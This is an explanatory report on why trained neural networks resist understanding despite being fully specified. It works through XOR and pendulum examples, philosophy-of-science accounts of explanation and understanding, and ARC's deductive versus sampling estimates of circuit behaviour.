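# Experimental and Deductive Understanding of Neural Networks

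## A trained network is fully specified and still not understood

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a probability for each kind of object the photograph might show. Its designers choose the form of the function but leave many of the numbers in it unset. A computer program then adjusts those numbers using a large collection of examples until the function's answers are mostly right. The result is a trained network. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use trained networks.

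To understand a mathematical model, scientists usually derive its behaviour from its equations. To understand a trained network, researchers mostly run experiments. They record the numbers inside it while it runs, change some of them and observe the effect on the output, much as a physiologist might study a nerve. It is an open question whether such experiments can give the same understanding as a derivation. The question is odd because the network's equations did not have to be discovered and are already stored in a file.

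### Units, layers and training

Neural networks are built from units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*). The most common such function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. The units' outputs are called activations, and they change with every input.

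The non-linear step makes depth useful. Without it, two consecutive layers would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to a single layer W′x + b′. By repeating this step, a hundred layers could also be reduced to one.

A network small enough to work by hand computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Kang's lecture slides, *L2 deep feedforward networks*, give a solution with two hidden ReLU units and nine parameters. All four weights into the hidden units are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the weights into the output are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. The network therefore computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. When both inputs are 1, the hidden units receive 2 and 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give hidden activations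 of 1 and 0 and an output of 1, and for (0, 0) the hidden activations and the output are all 0.

A person picked those nine numbers, but in a real network an optimisation procedure sets the parameters, using a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. For a network that returns probabilities, the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.74 gives a loss of about 0.3, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the program calculates, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

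One of the textbook's examples shows the size of such a step. A single unit has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5, and receives the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias is 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into 0.70. If the right answer is 1, the slope of the loss for the first weight is (0.70 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.15, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves that weight from 0.2 to 0.215. Training repeatedly updates every parameter at once in this way. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for the earlier layers by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss.

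Training starts from small random weights. The random seed, an integer the programmer gives the random-number generator, determines these weights and usually the order of the training examples. With another seed, the same code and data produce different final weights, often with much the same accuracy. Many different sets of weights can even produce the same function. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the exclusive-or network, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input. So nobody chose any single weight for a reason, and its value means little apart from the others.

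### The puzzle

The exclusive-or network takes a minute to understand, but that understanding does not carry over to large networks, even though they consist of the same sort of arithmetic. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They add that students understand this code perfectly well, but that nobody they know feels able to grasp the millions of weights that make up the network after training. Although every weight is available, they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights and the elementary operations. *Understanding understanding* (2020) says more bluntly that even when one can write the function down and read out every parameter, "we just stand around and speculate what the heck it really does".

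The networks that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind are now old: AlexNet for images, AlphaGo for the board game Go, and GPT-2 for text. Researchers still make the same complaint. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. According to the second International AI Safety Report (2026), quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the behaviour of general-purpose models is hard to predict "even for developers".

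Lillicrap and Kording argue that a complete description of a network helps so little because understanding requires a short description, and a short one may not exist. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, but Lillicrap and Kording report that networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, cannot readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and people cannot understand the small network either. They attribute this to the world the network has to represent. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. These facts follow from no principle, so a network has to store them to match what the adult knows.

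They do not rule out that someone may yet find a compact account. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful. It says that nothing guarantees a satisfying description of every trained network, but that it seems reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of all the weights and activities. This standard is easy to meet, since the 100,000-parameter imitation is already shorter than the network it imitates.

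The other half of the puzzle is that anyone can repeat a run exactly. This is true of the mathematical function, but not always of the service that a company sells. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models give varying answers even at temperature zero, the setting at which the program always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this order depends on how many other users' requests the machine is processing in the same batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, described in tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large language model from the Chinese company Alibaba,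 produced 80 different completions. With code that keeps the order of the sums fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. A researcher who runs the network on her own machine can therefore repeat a run exactly if she takes the trouble, so the puzzle remains.

### An empirical science of formal objects

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) class it as a natural science, like physics and biology, rather than a formal science, like algebra and decision theory. Formal sciences study abstract objects and prove things from axioms, while natural sciences form hypotheses about physical phenomena and test them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider interpretability a strange natural science because its objects are both artificial and formal. A network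 is a mathematical object that people made, yet researchers study it by observing it, making conjectures and trying to refute them.

Research on neural networks reverses the order of work in physics. An astronomer starts with the observed positions of planets and uses mathematics to describe them. The equations are a guess about nature, and better measurements may overturn them. Researchers studying a network have its exact equations from the start and use observation to make sense of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this position to that of a physicist who knew every particle and force perfectly and could measure and move each atom at will. She would still have work to do before she could explain a thunderstorm. The variables that would explain a network's behaviour, called features, are generally not single weights or units, and researchers have to posit them and then look for them, as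 physicists did with subatomic particles.

This seems right as a description of what people in the field do. It does not show that they have to work this way, and a reader who thinks all of a program's properties can be deduced from its text may see the experiments as a stopgap.

Temperature and pressure predict much of what a gas will do, even though nobody can list the state of every atom in it. Perhaps a network has similarly useful summary quantities. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the brain does, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Trained weights look more like brain cells, since each one is the result of a long history of small updates.

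Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, that is, when they do well on data they never trained on. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and say that without it mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, would be intractable. Part of the disagreement may be only apparent, because Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example is about stored facts, while the principle is about algorithms. A network's algorithms could be compact enough to understand even if its stored facts are not. Nobody knows how much of a large network consists of each.

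### Two ways to study a trained network

One approach is to reason from the weights to the behaviour. For the exclusive-or network this takes a few lines. Write s for x₁ + x₂. When s is at most 0, both hidden units are off and the output is 0. When s is between 0 and 1, only h₁ is on and the output is s. When s is above 1, both are on and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. This gives the output for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has run. It also explains why (1, 1) yields 0, since past a sum of 1, h₂ lowers the output twice as fast as h₁ raises it. This method considers each combination of units that can be on, and each further unit can double the number of cases, so a thousand hidden units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Researchers who apply this approach to larger networks therefore often accept less than a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic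 explanations and surprise accounting* describes estimates that assume there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out, just as one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. The motive, according to Wu's thesis in the same line of work, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), is that running a network on random inputs can easily show that it has some property, but not why. Wu's estimates are meant to work without anyone intuitively understanding any part of the network, so a successful derivation need not improve anyone's understanding of it.

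The other approach is to experiment on the network's internals. An experimenter who knew nothing of the algebra could record the hidden activations of the exclusive-or network on its four inputs and notice, as Jurafsky and Martin do, that the two inputs with the answer 1 produce the same activations, (1, 0). She could then hold h₂ at zero and run the four inputs again. Only the output for (1, 1) would change, from 0 to 2. She would correctly conclude that h₂ handles the case where both inputs are on, but she would not learn from these four runs that the input (3, 3) gives −4. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same procedure for networks far too large for algebra. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. When a test fails, they try a different division or a different hypothesis.

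### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who want to understand neural networks may want any of three things. They may want to know how one particular network, with its weights fixed, gets from input to output. They may want to know how networks learn, that is, why gradient descent on a certain kind of data tends to find parameters that also do well on new data. Or they may want to use a network to learn about its subject matter. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, ask what people could learn about protein folding from a network that predicts protein structures better than any human-designed tool.

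Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Lillicrap and Kording think that, at present, understanding has to come from the learning process, because architecture, loss and learning rule fit into a few equations and are more useful to anyone who wants to build a variant. They may well be right, but the owner of a particular network still couldn't learn from those equations why it rejected a particular photograph. Understanding a network is also different from understanding its subject matter. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which is a discovery about how the models work and not about fish. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise distinguish explanations of networks themselves from explanations of a network's results in some task such as medical diagnosis.

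From here on, this report is mainly about how a particular trained network works. It covers theories of learning where they might help answer that question. What networks can teach us about proteins or fish is a separate question.

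## What deriving a model's behaviour gives a scientist

Physics students often learn about derivation from the pendulum, a weight that swings on a string. They can measure its period, the time it takes to swing out and back, with a stopwatch, or they can derive it from Newton's laws. Both methods give the same number for any one pendulum, which makes it easy to see what else the derivation provides.

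### The period of a pendulum

Let the bob have mass m and the string length L, and let θ be the angle between the string and the vertical. Gravity pulls the bob down with a force mg, where g is about 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth. The tension of the string balances the part of this force that points along the string, and the rest, mg sin θ, pulls the bob back along its arc. The bob's acceleration along the arc is Lθ″, where θ″ is the rate of change of its angular speed. Force equals mass times acceleration, so

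mLθ″ = −mg sin θ.

The mass appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. Gravity pulls a heavier bob harder, but a heavier bob is also harder to accelerate by the same factor. This leaves θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ.

For small angles in radians, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. At 5 degrees they differ by about 0.13%. Replacing sin θ with θ turns the equation into θ″ = −(g/L)θ. A cosine solves this, because differentiating a cosine twice gives the same cosine times a negative constant. A bob released from the angle θ₀ therefore follows θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t). A cosine repeats each time its argument grows by 2π, so the period is T = 2π√(L/g). A pendulum one metre long has a period of 2.006 seconds.

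The same equation also shows what the approximation costs. Conservation of energy gives the bob's speed at every angle, and adding up the time it spends on each stretch of the arc gives the exact period:

T = 4√(L/g) ∫ dφ/√(1 − k² sin² φ), with φ running from 0 to π/2 and k = sin(θ₀/2).

Here φ is a variable that tracks the bob from its lowest point to its highest. When k is small, the expression under the integral is close to 1 + ½k² sin² φ. The average of sin² φ over this range is ½, so the period is about 2π√(L/g) × (1 + k²/4). Since k is about θ₀/2, the correction factor is 1 + θ₀²/16. For a swing of 30 degrees (0.524 radians), it adds 1.7%. For a swing of 90 degrees, it adds 15%, but the true increase is 18%, so a swing that large needs a further correction.

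The derivation also guarantees a limit on the simple formula's error, without anyone having to time a pendulum. The expression under the integral is always between 1 and 1/cos(θ₀/2), so for a swing of 30 degrees the true period is longer than the formula's value by less than 3.6%.

### Five tests

Suppose a student who knows no mechanics times 100 pendulums, from 2 centimetres to 2 metres long in steps of 2 centimetres, using the same bob and releasing it at 5 degrees each time. A friend trains a small ReLU network on her table to predict period from length. For a length of 51 centimetres, the formula for a pendulum's period gives 1.433 seconds. The midpoint between her entries for 50 and 52 centimetres gives the same value, and a well-trained network will come close. So a correct prediction here isn't enough to distinguish the formula, the table and the network.

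*Scope* is the range of cases a result covers. The formula covers every length. For 8 metres it gives 5.67 seconds, whereas a straight line through the last two rows of the table would give 7.1, even if her measurements were perfect. A ReLU network with one input also extrapolates in a straight line. Its output is made of straight pieces, and because it has finitely many units, there is a last bend after which the output stays straight. The true curve follows the square root of the length and keeps flattening, so the network must go badly wrong for long enough pendulums, whatever its weights.

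A result passes the test of *reason* if it shows what the behaviour depends on and why. The student could repeat her measurements with ten different bobs and find that mass made no difference. The derivation shows that this is because mass enters once through gravity and once through inertia, and the two effects cancel.

With a derivation, a scientist can answer *what-if questions* about changes to something that the observations held fixed. For example, the scientist can calculate that a one-metre pendulum has a period of 4.94 seconds on the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s². The table and the network can't be used to predict this, because the table has no column for gravity and the network has no input for it.

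An *error bound* is a limit on how wrong a result can be. The network's owner can keep 20 rows out of training and measure the network's average error on them. This average is a fair estimate of the error for other lengths chosen in the same way, but it doesn't limit the error at any single length. The derived bound limits the error at each length, but only for an ideal pendulum. Air resistance and a stretching string need their own corrections, and only measurement can establish that a real pendulum is close enough to the ideal one.

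A result is *graspable* if a person can hold it in mind and use it unaided. For example, anyone who knows the formula for a pendulum's period can see that making the string four times as long doubles the period.

The table has some value on this last test, because a student who studied it long enough might notice the square-root rule. Galileo published that rule in 1638, almost fifty years before Newton published the laws from which it follows. So experiment can lead to a short rule that covers far more than the cases observed. Newton's laws added the reason for the rule, its dependence on gravity and the point at which it starts to fail.

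### Explanation as deduction

The philosopher Carl Hempel made this kind of derivation the pattern for all scientific explanation. In the account he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, scientists explain an event by deducing a statement of it from general laws and particular facts. For the pendulum, the laws are Newton's, the particular facts are the length of the string and the strength of gravity, and the conclusion is a period of 2.006 seconds. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes such an explanation as including a belated prediction, since anyone who had known the laws and facts beforehand could have predicted the event.

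The standard counterexample is a flagpole 10 metres tall, which casts a shadow of 11.9 metres when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon. Anyone can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and the deduction explains that length. But anyone can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the same law. This second deduction meets Hempel's conditions equally well, yet it does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

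The pendulum formula works in both directions too. We can deduce from a period of 2 seconds that the string is 99.4 centimetres long, but the period did not cause the string to be that long. (A clockmaker may have cut the string to get that period, but then her plan explains the length, and she used the laws of mechanics only to work out where to cut.) Deductions can run from effects to causes as easily as from causes to effects, but explanations usually can't. Many philosophers therefore require an explanation to do something more, such as describe a cause or a mechanism, or show what would happen if someone intervened.

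An explanation should also leave out irrelevant information, which Beisbart makes a condition of any explanation. "All salt under a spell dissolves in water, and this salt is under a spell" validly implies that the salt will dissolve, but the spell doesn't make it dissolve.

Both objections matter for trained networks because deductions about a network's outputs are easy to obtain. The computer carries one out whenever it runs the network, but that deduction uses every weight and every part of the input, including those that made no difference to the answer. A deduction from the weights has to be better than this one to help anyone understand the network.

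### Seeing consequences without calculating them

Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, emphasises the person who uses the theory. In his account, as Beisbart summarises it, someone understands a phenomenon if she has an explanation that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on a theory that is intelligible to her. A theory is intelligible to her if she can see what follows from it without doing exact calculations. A physicist can tell without calculating that a pendulum clock will run slow on a mountain, where gravity is slightly weaker. A student who has memorised the formula but has to compute every case understands the pendulum less well, although both deduce the same numbers.

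Alison Hills has proposed a more detailed list of abilities. A person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the facts that explain it. Given the conclusion, she can also supply the explanation. In similar cases, she can reason both from the facts to the conclusion and from the conclusion to its explanation.

The abilities a scientist gains from deriving a model's behaviour are better evidence of understanding than the feeling of having understood. Beisbart cites J. D. Trout's warning that people have had this feeling about many explanations that, by current standards, explain very little. We should likewise test a result's graspability by seeing what people can do with it.

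### Proofs that nobody can follow

A mathematical deduction can be completely certain and still bring little understanding. For example, if every pair of six points is joined by a red or blue line, some three of the points must form a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. A computer can prove this by checking all 32,768 ways to colour the 15 lines.

There is also a short proof. Five lines leave any given point, so at least three of them have the same colour, say red. If a red line joins any two of the three points at the far ends of these lines, it completes a red triangle with the first point. Otherwise, the lines among those three points are all blue and form a blue triangle. The proof also shows why the argument fails for five points, where only four lines leave each point and can split evenly between the colours. A pentagon with red sides and blue diagonals has no triangle in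 a single colour.

For some theorems, only the computer's kind of proof is known. One concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in 2016 that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this becomes impossible once 7,825 is included. The number of colourings to rule out has more than 2,300 digits, far too many to try one by one, so their program split the problem into about a million cases and ruled out each by logical steps. The full proof took up around 200 terabytes.

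The proof rules out every colouring of the first 7,825 numbers, with no margin of error. But nobody can read it, and it gives almost no reason why the limit falls at 7,825 rather than 5,000 or 50,000. It also helps little with nearby questions, such as what happens with three colours.

Philosophers had already argued about the computer-aided proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. According to Beisbart, Thomas Tymoczko claimed in 1979 that humans cannot survey the inferences in such a proof, and Paul Teller answered that they can, with the computer's help. Teller's answer may settle whether people are entitled to believe the theorem. It is less useful to those who want to know why the theorem is true, because checking each step by computer does not give them a reason they can use elsewhere.

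### Simulations

Many calculations in physics also take more steps than anyone can follow. If one pendulum hangs from the bob of another, the equations of motion still fit in a few lines, but they have no general solution of the kind that gave the period above, so physicists have a computer calculate the motion in small steps. At a thousand steps per second of motion, one minute takes 60,000 steps. Each is a deduction from Newton's laws, apart from small errors due to rounding and the step size.

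In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of the process that bears on what it justifies her in believing. The definition depends on the person and the time, so the same process can be opaque to a physicist and transparent to someone who thinks faster. San Pedro reports that Humphreys sees the problem as largely a consequence of an "anthropocentric predicament", the question of how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that rely on computation.

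This may not be a new problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss's early view that simulation continues ordinary mathematical modelling and raises few new philosophical issues. Humphreys was replying to them. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke compare simulations with neural networks in particle physics. They trace the opacity of simulations to complexity and that of deep learning to its training method, and conclude that both kinds are continuous with opacity in science done without computers.

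Still, the physicist with the double pendulum can't follow her program's 60,000 steps, but she knows that each one applies Newton's laws, because a programmer put the laws there. Beisbart thinks this is why an opaque simulation can provide explanations. A scientist who uses a trained network has no such assurance about its steps.

### Networks as scientific models

Scientists already use networks for work they used to do with simulations. Beisbart's main example is a set of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather. The networks take in the state of the atmosphere at two earlier times, along with some information on terrain and sunlight, and predict four variables across the globe. They did only slightly worse than a leading European forecasting model, although their designers had built in almost no meteorology. Philosophers disagree about whether such a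 network helps a scientist understand the weather, and their answers depend on how much she needs to know about the network itself.

Boge, writing alone in 2022, was pessimistic. Each symbol in the pendulum equation stands for something, such as a length or the strength of gravity. As Beisbart reports Boge's argument, a network's internal variables and parameters don't represent anything in the system it models. On this view, the network is an instrument for prediction, and only its inputs and outputs have meaning. The handbook chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* likewise points out that learned models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, whereas other statistical models do, even when fitted to data.

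Boge also separates two ways a network can be opaque. People may not know how training arrived at the parameters, or what the network learned from the data. A complete record of the training run could show them the first but not the second. According to Boge, a network can still contribute to understanding if scientists know what its inputs and outputs mean, work out what it represents, and connect this to a mechanism in the world.

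Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, identifies a different obstacle, "link uncertainty", which is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real phenomenon. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Coins of two kinds lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After some rounds the board is segregated, even though every coin would accept a neighbourhood in which most of the others differ from it. The model shows how segregation could arise without institutional racism, and understanding this doesn't require following each coin or knowing what programming language a computer version uses. Finding out whether segregation did arise this way in real cities took evidence about what people prefer.

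She then compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque:

- Deep Patient learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its designers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that the number of tests in a record tells little about who will develop it. This suggests to Sullivan that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions and not only disease.
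- A second network recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the white skin that made up most of the training photographs.
- A third guesses sexual orientation from faces. Given five photographs of each person, it picked out the gay man from a pair of men 91% of the time. Its designers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also relied on grooming and on the conventions of dating-site pictures.

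Sullivan argues that the melanoma network gives the most understanding and the face network the least, and that since opacity is the same in all three, the link must make the difference. This is a good argument that the link matters but a weaker one that opacity doesn't, because a comparison that holds opacity fixed cannot show its effect. The Schelling case only partly makes up for this, because everyone knows the rule the coins follow. Sullivan accepts that people could understand little with a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. For networks, she thinks it is enough to have general knowledge of the training process and maps of which parts of an image influenced the output most.

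Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that the answer depends on what "understanding" means. They argue that Sullivan is right in a weak sense of the word, but that her claim is then not very significant. If understanding means being able to explain why something happens, they argue, our poor understanding of networks does limit what we can understand with them. Beisbart later adds that Sullivan does not consider explanations of how things actually come about, as opposed to how they might. This is not quite fair, because she discusses such explanations for all three networks and says that a network can provide them once the link is secure.

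In his own paper, Beisbart tests that claim on what he calls the simple setting, in which a scientist trains a network, uses it successfully to predict some event and knows little else about it. He asks whether she then understands why the event occurs. He requires that there be an explanation, that it be at least roughly correct, and that she accept it, have grounds for accepting it and be able to reason with it. He then writes out the network's prediction as an argument. The first premise gives the input values, the second is that the world maps inputs to outputs as the network's function does, and the output follows from the two. Nothing in this argument is recognisably a law, a cause or a mechanism. The second premise might break down into laws if someone analysed the network, but until someone does, the scientist has no explanation to accept or to reason with.

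The pendulum network seems to support his view. It is accurate for lengths between 2 centimetres and 2 metres, and its link to real pendulums could hardly be stronger. Yet a student who had only the network would not know why a one-metre pendulum takes two seconds to swing back and forth. A student who also knew mechanics would, but the explanation would come from the mechanics. Sullivan considers a similar worry, that the supporting evidence might provide all the understanding, and answers that the model is still needed after the link is secure. That may be true for skin cancer, where no formula exists, but it is not true for the pendulum, where mechanics supplies one.

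Researchers have found a law inside a network in at least one case. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets, searched for a simple formula that matched its internal values, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws from the start. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Recovering the law was still an achievement, because the masses were unknown and many bodies pull on one another at once.

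Beisbart has no objection in principle to the idea that very broad success might show that a network has found the right laws, even if nobody can see them. But he thinks present networks cover so narrow a range that they could succeed by picking up correlations. This is plausible for a weather network, but less obviously so for a large language model that answers questions on almost any subject.

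Networks do better on what-if questions, because a scientist can change an input and run them again. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with another kind of learned model, trained on the Earth's temperature record. It reproduced the observed warming when its inputs included the human contribution to the Earth's energy balance, but not when that contribution was left out. Beisbart accepts that such runs can identify a partial cause. They do so only if the model matches the real relationship and the altered input is not a proxy for a cause missing from the model. Researchers need prior knowledge to be sure that both conditions hold.

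So the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Beisbart agrees that networks can contribute to understanding when people investigate with them, and Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that neuroscientists who use networks face any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that the networks themselves often understand, in that they contain an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. He adds that this understanding generally falls short of the scientific ideal, partly because it unifies different phenomena only weakly.

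Sullivan's main defence of opaque models does not apply when researchers want to understand the network itself. A researcher who has the weights has the object she wants to explain, so there is no gap between model and world for further evidence to close. Sullivan grants that hidden implementation details can prevent people from understanding how a model works. In that case they lack an informative description of what the network does at a higher level than its units and connections, as Beisbart also says of the weather networks.

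## Deductive and inductive evidence about a fixed network

Once training ends, questions about a network's behaviour have exact answers. Suppose a network classifies black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, and a researcher wants to know what fraction of all such images it classifies as "cat". The weights determine this fraction, but there are 2⁶⁴ possible images, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to run. The researcher has to estimate the fraction, either by reasoning from the weights or by running the network on some of the images.

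### Reasoning from structure and reasoning from cases

Wu calls reasoning deductive if it "directly appeals to structural properties of the expression of interest to infer other properties". Here the expression is the network, written out as a formula. Reasoning is inductive if it extends properties observed in a small set of cases to a broader class of similar cases. Wu calls both definitions informal because nobody has a formal theory of heuristic reasoning, reasoning that can convince people without being logically sound.

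Measuring a network's average loss on a sample of data is inductive in this sense. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It has held for every such number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and believing it for that reason is also inductive. Proof by mathematical induction is deductive despite its name, since it derives each case from the one before.

The distinction comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They work mostly with boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn a list of bits into a single bit. They place the facts about a circuit on three levels, with its definition at the top, structural facts that follow from the definition in the middle, and its outputs on particular inputs at the bottom. For the exclusive-or network of the first section,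 the definition is the nine parameters, one structural fact is that the output falls once the inputs add up to more than 1, and the bottom level holds outputs such as 0 for (1, 1).

Deduction goes down these levels, from the definition to the structure to the outputs. Someone reasoning inductively starts with some outputs, infers that something at a higher level produced their pattern, and predicts other outputs without identifying what that something is.

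### Proof, deductive estimate and sampling

Proof gives a researcher the most confidence in a result, random sampling the next most, and a deductive estimate usually the least. Christiano and colleagues concede this. They find it more convincing to see a circuit output 1 on 1,000 random inputs than to have a heuristic argument that it nearly always outputs 1, because the argument may leave out something important. Sampling also provides statistical guarantees, whereas a deductive estimate often has no error bound.

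Sampling is the least useful method for someone who wants to know the reason for a result, and Christiano and colleagues use an argument from cryptography to show why. A programmer can scramble a circuit so that it computes the same function but its workings become unreadable. Sampling gives the same estimate for the scrambled circuit as for the original, so the estimate can't contain any information about the workings. An efficient proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would have to undo the scrambling.

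The word "efficient" matters because anyone can also prove the claim by running every input, scrambled or not. Christiano and colleagues accept such a proof as deductive but consider it a bad explanation. They tentatively suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length. Take a circuit with 20 input bits that always outputs 1. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs, and if each output were a coin toss, the probability of all ones would be 2 to the power −1,048,576. Running every input raises this probability to 1 but makes the explanation 1,048,576 steps long, so the score (with logarithms to base 2) does not change. They think this exact formula is too crude, since not every step of an argument is equally surprising, but it does capture what was wrong with the computer's check of all 32,768 colourings in the triangle problem of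 the previous section.

### A hundred inputs out of a million

Sampling is inductive even when the inputs are not random, because the researcher assumes that the inputs she has not run behave like those she has. A programmer can replace the random inputs with a fixed list from a pseudorandom generator, a formula whose outputs look random. The estimate is then the same every time and, as far as anyone knows, just as accurate. Christiano and colleagues point out that the researcher learns no more from it about why the circuit behaves as it does.

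Suppose she runs the 20-bit circuit on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average output. Wu works out what a purely deductive estimator should give instead. Before it has any information, its estimate is ½ for every input. The 100 runs establish 100 outputs and leave the other 1,048,476 at ½, so the new estimate is

(½ × 1,048,476 + 100) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.50005.

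The runs give no evidence of a feature of the circuit that links its outputs, so each observed output affects only its own term in the average. ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies the same rule to a circuit with n input bits for which a simple argument suggests an average of 0. Observing 100 outputs of 1 should raise the estimate to 100/2ⁿ.

The estimate of 0.50005 is a terrible guide to what to believe. If half of the circuit's outputs were 1, the chance of drawing 100 ones at random would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so anyone betting on the next output should bet on 1. Christiano and colleagues similarly say that if twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) stopped turning up at the expected rate, people should at some point trust the observations over the argument that predicts more of them. They expect realistic reasoning to need both deduction and induction, but they isolate the deductive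 part because they think it is simpler and less well studied.

The figure is better read as a measure of how much of the circuit's behaviour the known structure explains. The gap between 0.50005 and 1 shows that almost all of that behaviour is still unexplained. The rule also has the practical advantage of working however the inputs were chosen. If a salesman picked the 100 inputs because they give 1, sampling gives a badly misleading estimate, while the deductive estimate rises by exactly as much as those outputs justify. Declining to generalise is therefore reasonable as long as nobody treats the deductive estimate as a forecast. ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit always outputs 1, a short explanation exists that would raise the deductive estimate to 1.

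### The presumption of independence

Deductive estimates need default guesses, such as the ½ above. The most important default is to treat two quantities as independent when we know nothing about how they are connected. For example, we estimate the probability that both A and B happen by multiplying our estimates of their separate probabilities. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in nearly the same form in 2012. It is a presumption because anyone who finds a connection can overturn it.

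Their main example is the number of twin primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N. That estimate grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, although nobody has proved it.

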